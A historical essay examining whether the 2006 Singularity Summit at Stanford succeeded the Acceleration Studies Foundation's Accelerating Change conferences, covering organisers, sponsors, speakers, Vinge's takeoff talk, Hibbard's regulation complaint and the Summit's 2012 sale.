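The two organisations also had very different purposes. From 2000 to 2006, according to Timelines, the Singularity Institute gave its mission in tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In the 2004 bulletin, it said it planned to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, a "seed AI" that would improve itself. It had confirmed two members of a development team and was looking for more. It would not start the project until someone had proved that the net result would be good for humanity, so Yudkowsky's theoretical work had to come first.

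The institute chose AI over other routes to greater intelligence because a small group could start work on it more easily than on connecting brains to electronics, and because the institute guessed that AI would arrive sooner. If so, anyone who wanted the singularity to go well had to make sure the AI was safe.

In September 2005 the Acceleration Studies Foundation described its work as research, education, consulting and "selective advocacy", and one of its aims was to improve futures studies as a field.

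This reflected a disagreement about what kind of event the singularity would be. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* presents it as the outcome of centuries-old trends in computing, due in 20 to 140 years depending on the expert. A reader of Fight Aging! quoted the Singularity Institute's website as calling the singularity "something that we can actually go out and do", as opposed to something that "inevitably happens to humanity". The second phrase fairly describes Smart's developmental view.

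Emerson answered that reader in the spring of 2006. He said that some of the website was four or five years out of date, and that the institute would first research whether Friendly AI was viable and build one only if the research showed that it was. He added that he was not confident an intelligence explosion would turn out well and disliked how few people were studying the problem.

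## Was the 2006 Singularity Summit a successor to Accelerating Change?

The Singularity Summit covered part of the same subject as Accelerating Change and had several of the same speakers, but the foundation did not host it and is not listed among its sponsors. The Summit was also a different kind of event. It was free, lasted one day and was almost entirely about superintelligence. The foundation has since come close to describing the Summit as a replacement for its own conferences, though the dates it gives don't fit that account well.

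### The day at Stanford

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the Summit on Saturday 13 May 2006. The program and the Singularity Institute had announced it together a month earlier in a press release, which Yudkowsky posted to SL4 as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). Thiel and Emerson were to moderate. The talks were scheduled to run from nine to five in Stanford Memorial Auditorium, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006).

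Entry was free but required a reservation. *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, an event listing by michaelroyames (2006), gave the number of seats as about 1,800. According to a comment below it, the organisers had just offered places to the first 200 people on the waiting list who replied. CNNMoney reported that the hall, the largest on campus, was full. If so, the Summit drew about five times as many people as the foundation had advertised for its 2005 conference, although a free event on one Saturday is easier to fill than a three-day conference with paid tickets.

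Several speakers were sceptical or hostile. The author Bill McKibben opposed the new technologies outright. According to Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, a blog post by an attendee, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the singularity and mostly described his team's driverless car, which had won a race across the desert the year before.

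Smart spoke on systems theories of accelerating change. Dick Lepre, who wrote about the day on Daily Kos, was surprised by how many speakers and listeners feared disaster, but he admired Smart as "the one person speaking who seemed to have a comprehensive idea" of the good and the bad. Lepre introduced him to readers as "a guy named John Smart" and pointed them to the foundation's website. He had apparently not heard of Smart or the foundation before, so the Summit was bringing the foundation new readers as well as drawing on its existing ones.

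### Organisers and sponsors

Emerson and MIRI have described the Summit's origins differently. In spring 2006, Fight Aging! called the Singularity Institute the event's "principal driving force". Emerson replied that this was only partly accurate, because the Symbolic Systems Program was organising the Summit and the institute was a co-sponsor. The San Francisco Chronicle also called the institute a co-sponsor, in a preview excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. But MIRI later wrote that it had founded the conference with Kurzweil and Thiel. Singularity University (2012), a training organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, credited the institute at the top of a press release and Kurzweil and Thiel near the end of it.

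These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Stanford was the formal host, but the institute evidently did much of the work. The April announcement listed Emerson as the first press contact and gave his number at the institute for general enquiries. He also had a reason to stress Stanford's role, since a university's name would lend respectability to a controversial subject. MIRI wrote its account after running the series for years.

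None of these accounts gives the foundation a part in starting or running the Summit. The six co-sponsors in the April announcement were:

- Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund
- KurzweilAI.net
- the Singularity Institute
- the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group founded in 2004
- MINE, a design studio
- United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company

Clarium and KurzweilAI.net had both sponsored Accelerating Change 2005. They probably backed the Summit because Thiel and Kurzweil were personally involved in it, so their support is weak evidence of a link to the foundation. The foundation's other main sponsors in 2005 were SAP, Jurvetson's venture capital firm, Microsoft TV, Mozilla and Linden Lab (the company behind Second Life), and none of them co-sponsored the Summit.

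The shared campus is also weak evidence. The Acceleration Studies Foundation produced its own conferences at Stanford, and the university's formal involvement seems to have been small. In 2004, for instance, the foundation listed one Stanford laboratory, which studied how computers persuade people, as an organisational sponsor.

### The speakers

The April announcement named 13 speakers. The table compares their known parts in Accelerating Change with the Summit talks that MIRI lists.

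| Speaker | Known part in Accelerating Change | Talk at the 2006 Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Speaker, 2003 and 2005 | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? |
| Steve Jurvetson | Speaker, 2003 and 2005; moderator, 2004 | None listed |
| John Smart | Organiser; speaker, 2005 | Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change |
| K. Eric Drexler | Speaker, 2003 | Productive Nanosystems: Toward a Super-Exponential Threshold in Physical Technology |
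| Christine Peterson | Speaker, 2003 | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity |
| Nick Bostrom | Speaker, 2003 | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks |
| Peter Thiel | Advertised for 2005, but not on the September list | Introduction, with Emerson and Todd Davies of Stanford |
| Douglas Hofstadter | None known | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario |
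| Sebastian Thrun | None known | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars |
| Cory Doctorow | None known | Singularity or Dark Age? |
| Max More | None known | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom? |
| Bill McKibben | None known | Being good enough |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None known | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion |

Five of the 13 were on the partial list of 2003 speakers that Emerson posted to SL4, and Smart had organised that conference. The overlap could be slightly larger, because the 2003 publicity names only 20 of the 24 speakers. Jurvetson may not have spoken at the Summit, though he could have joined one of its two panels.

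The overlap with 2005 is smaller. Only Kurzweil, Jurvetson and Smart were on the list that the Acceleration Studies Foundation published that September. Thiel was not on it, although the Acceleration Studies Foundation (2005) was still advertising him in its 28 July newsletter.

So the Summit's line-up was closer to that of the 2003 conference, which Emerson had helped to run, than to that of the one held eight months earlier. This fits the idea that Emerson brought contacts with him to the Singularity Institute. The Summit also planned to show McKibben, speaking from Maine, on a life-size 3D display by Teleportec, the company whose link had failed for Kurzweil in 2003.

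But the overlap could have arisen without Emerson. Anyone planning a singularity conference in 2006 would have thought of Kurzweil and Drexler, and the institute could have reached Bostrom through TransVision, the transhumanist meeting it had sponsored. Several groups were drawing on the same small pool of well-known speakers.

### Vinge's talk and the Summit's subject

Vinge's 2005 keynote, "Can We Avoid a Hard Takeoff?", is the closest match in subject to the Summit. In the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge described a hard takeoff as a transition that might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He found many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, which he said would be more like a natural disaster than a social change and might leave no room for planning. He suggested that it could start as a side effect of an innocent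 experiment or as the climax of a military arms race.

Vinge thought that banning research would be futile. He preferred to make a soft takeoff more likely through intelligence amplification, which means using technology to make people smarter. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without any thought of the singularity. If it succeeded, people might be able to keep up with events as they approached a runaway, and keep some control over them.

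Vinge also gave an objection from his friend Mike Gannis that amplifying human brains could be more dangerous than building machines from scratch, because brains carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history that machines need not inherit. Vinge accepted this as a real danger, but since nobody could stop secret military work on amplification, he wanted to encourage public research and spread its benefits as widely as possible.

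Vinge didn't think the singularity was certain. He suggested that it might fail to happen if, for example, the maximum effectiveness of software grew only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so even exponential progress in chips would produce only linear gains. He imagined a future of old software "thousands of years deep".

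Takeoff and catastrophe were central to the Summit as well. The organisers said Kurzweil would discuss whether the singularity would be soft or hard and how humans would stay in control. Bostrom would ask whether superintelligence could reduce existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. Yudkowsky would ask how people could shape an intelligence explosion to benefit humanity.

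The foundation had covered a wider range of topics than the Summit did. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Brief Overview* (2005) listed the singularity hypothesis as one of eight key questions. The Acceleration Studies Foundation (2005) also tried to have about half of that year's speakers address intelligence amplification, which it divided into 14 subthemes, including education, crime, health and spirituality. The Summit included Thrun's car and Drexler's nanotechnology, but it asked both men how their fields related to superintelligence or accelerating change.

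Some people would have seen the two as the same sort of event. Boing Boing's notice of the first Accelerating Change conference, *BB readers' discount for Stanford Singularity con* (2003), has nearly the same headline as its notice of the Summit three years later. The similarity isn't strong evidence that the Summit was a successor, since both events were at Stanford and Emerson was promoting both.

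Others treated the Summit as a beginning. A week afterwards, LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, called it "seminal" without mentioning Accelerating Change. LaBlogga complained that singularity thinkers worked in isolation and lacked a common vocabulary, and recommended an outreach organisation modelled on the Foresight Institute. The Acceleration Studies Foundation had been trying to do something similar for three years, but had evidently made little impression on LaBlogga.

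Hofstadter's Spiritual Robots Symposium is another possible forerunner of the Summit, since he was also on the Summit programme. In the 2003 Slashdot notice, gui noir dated the "standing-room-only" symposium to 2001 and wrote that it was the nearest the academic world had come to these subjects.

### Hibbard's complaint about regulation

Three days before the Summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that none of its speakers would argue for government regulation of AI. In Hibbard (2006), *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, he said he was trying to persuade readers only that someone should make the case for regulation, not that it was necessary. He wanted regulation to rest on a broad public movement, like the consumer safety and environmental movements, with treaties to cover intelligent weapons.

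Hibbard went through the most likely candidates. Bostrom had written about regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but not, as far as Hibbard knew, intelligent machines. Kurzweil doubted that regulation of AI could work, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's measures. By Hibbard's account, Yudkowsky was contemptuous of regulation and hoped that the Singularity Institute would build a friendly AI before governments had time to react. McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies, which Hibbard considered harmful and politically impossible.

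Hibbard was puzzled that the organisers had not invited James Hughes, a transhumanist who sat on one of the foundation's advisory boards. He also suggested inviting the Dalai Lama. Someone advised him to submit questions to the Summit instead, and he sent two messages.

Hughes did speak the following year. Bailey (2007) reports in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that Hughes suggested that if AIs were as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own them. Bailey, a science writer for the libertarian magazine Reason, replied that governments were themselves dangerous and that people could still build AIs in secret. There is no sign that Hibbard's letter led to the invitation, but it had identified a real gap. The institute did not hold the criticism against Hibbard. It awarded him a $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI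 behaviour, then named him a research associate in December 2012.

### Why Accelerating Change stopped

The Acceleration Studies Foundation had planned to continue its conference. In 2005 it described the event as taking place "each fall at Stanford University". On an archive page, it still invites readers to sign up for news of the next one, but describes the conference as "on hiatus since 2005" without giving a reason.

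In 2006 the foundation turned to the Metaverse Roadmap, a project to forecast the next 20 years of virtual worlds, augmented reality and related technologies. It held a Metaverse Roadmap Summit that year, probably on 5 and 6 May, a week before the Singularity Summit. The project ran into 2007.

The Roadmap's subject makes it a more plausible successor than the Singularity Summit to the 2004 conference, which the foundation now describes as having explored the metaverse. The Roadmap also seems to have kept more of the foundation's people. Elon University published interviews on the metaverse with 24 people, including Smart, Paffendorf and the technology writer Esther Dyson. Seven of the 24 had been on the foundation's September 2005 list, compared with three of the 13 speakers named for the Singularity Summit.

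The Acceleration Studies Foundation says on its home page that it turned its attention back to research "with the emergence of the Singularity Summit in 2006" and of similar organisations. It was still updating that page in 2025. This is the best evidence for calling the Summit a successor, since the foundation is describing its own decision and had no obvious reason to credit a competitor.

However, it dates the return to research to 2008, more than two years after its last conference. It also names two other organisations alongside the Summit. One, the Association of Professional Futurists, dates from 2002, before the first Accelerating Change conference, and had helped sponsor the second. The other, Singularity University, dates from 2008. The passage reads more like a general remark that other groups had come to do similar work than an explanation of why there was no conference in 2006.

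The page may also be unreliable on details after so long. It says Doug Engelbart spoke at the 2005 conference, but he is not on the September list, although he could have joined late.

The Summit could still have discouraged the foundation from holding a conference that autumn. A free event on the same campus, with Kurzweil as the main attraction, would have made it harder to sell tickets to people mainly interested in the singularity. It would have mattered less to those who came for virtual worlds or business software.

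### The Summit after 2006

The Singularity Institute's role was more open from the second year. Bailey reported that the institute had convened the 2007 Summit, which brought about 600 people to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco over a September weekend. The Summit had left the Stanford campus, but it now took place in Accelerating Change's usual season. By 2009 its prices were also similar to Accelerating Change's. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended that year's Summit in New York, where weekend tickets cost $498.

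More of the foundation's former speakers appeared at later summits. In 2007 they included Jurvetson, the AI researchers Peter Norvig and Neil Jacobstein, and the futurist Jamais Cascio, who gave a talk called "Metaverse Singularity". Vinge and Dyson followed in 2008. Brad Templeton and David Brin, who had debated each other at Accelerating Change 2004, spoke in 2009 and 2011. MIRI lists no further talk by Smart.

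Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit on 6 December 2012. It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain, so the institute had to find a new name. The institute was to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), executive director Luke Muehlhauser wrote that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough supporters and potential researchers for it to "pivot to research". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

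The foundation had therefore moved from conferences to research, much as the institute did four years later. A biography in Singularity Weblog's *John Smart: Accelerating Change Isn't Slowing Down* describes Smart as an adviser on futures studies and forecasting to Singularity University, the Summit's new owner, though he may not have held that post at the time of the sale.
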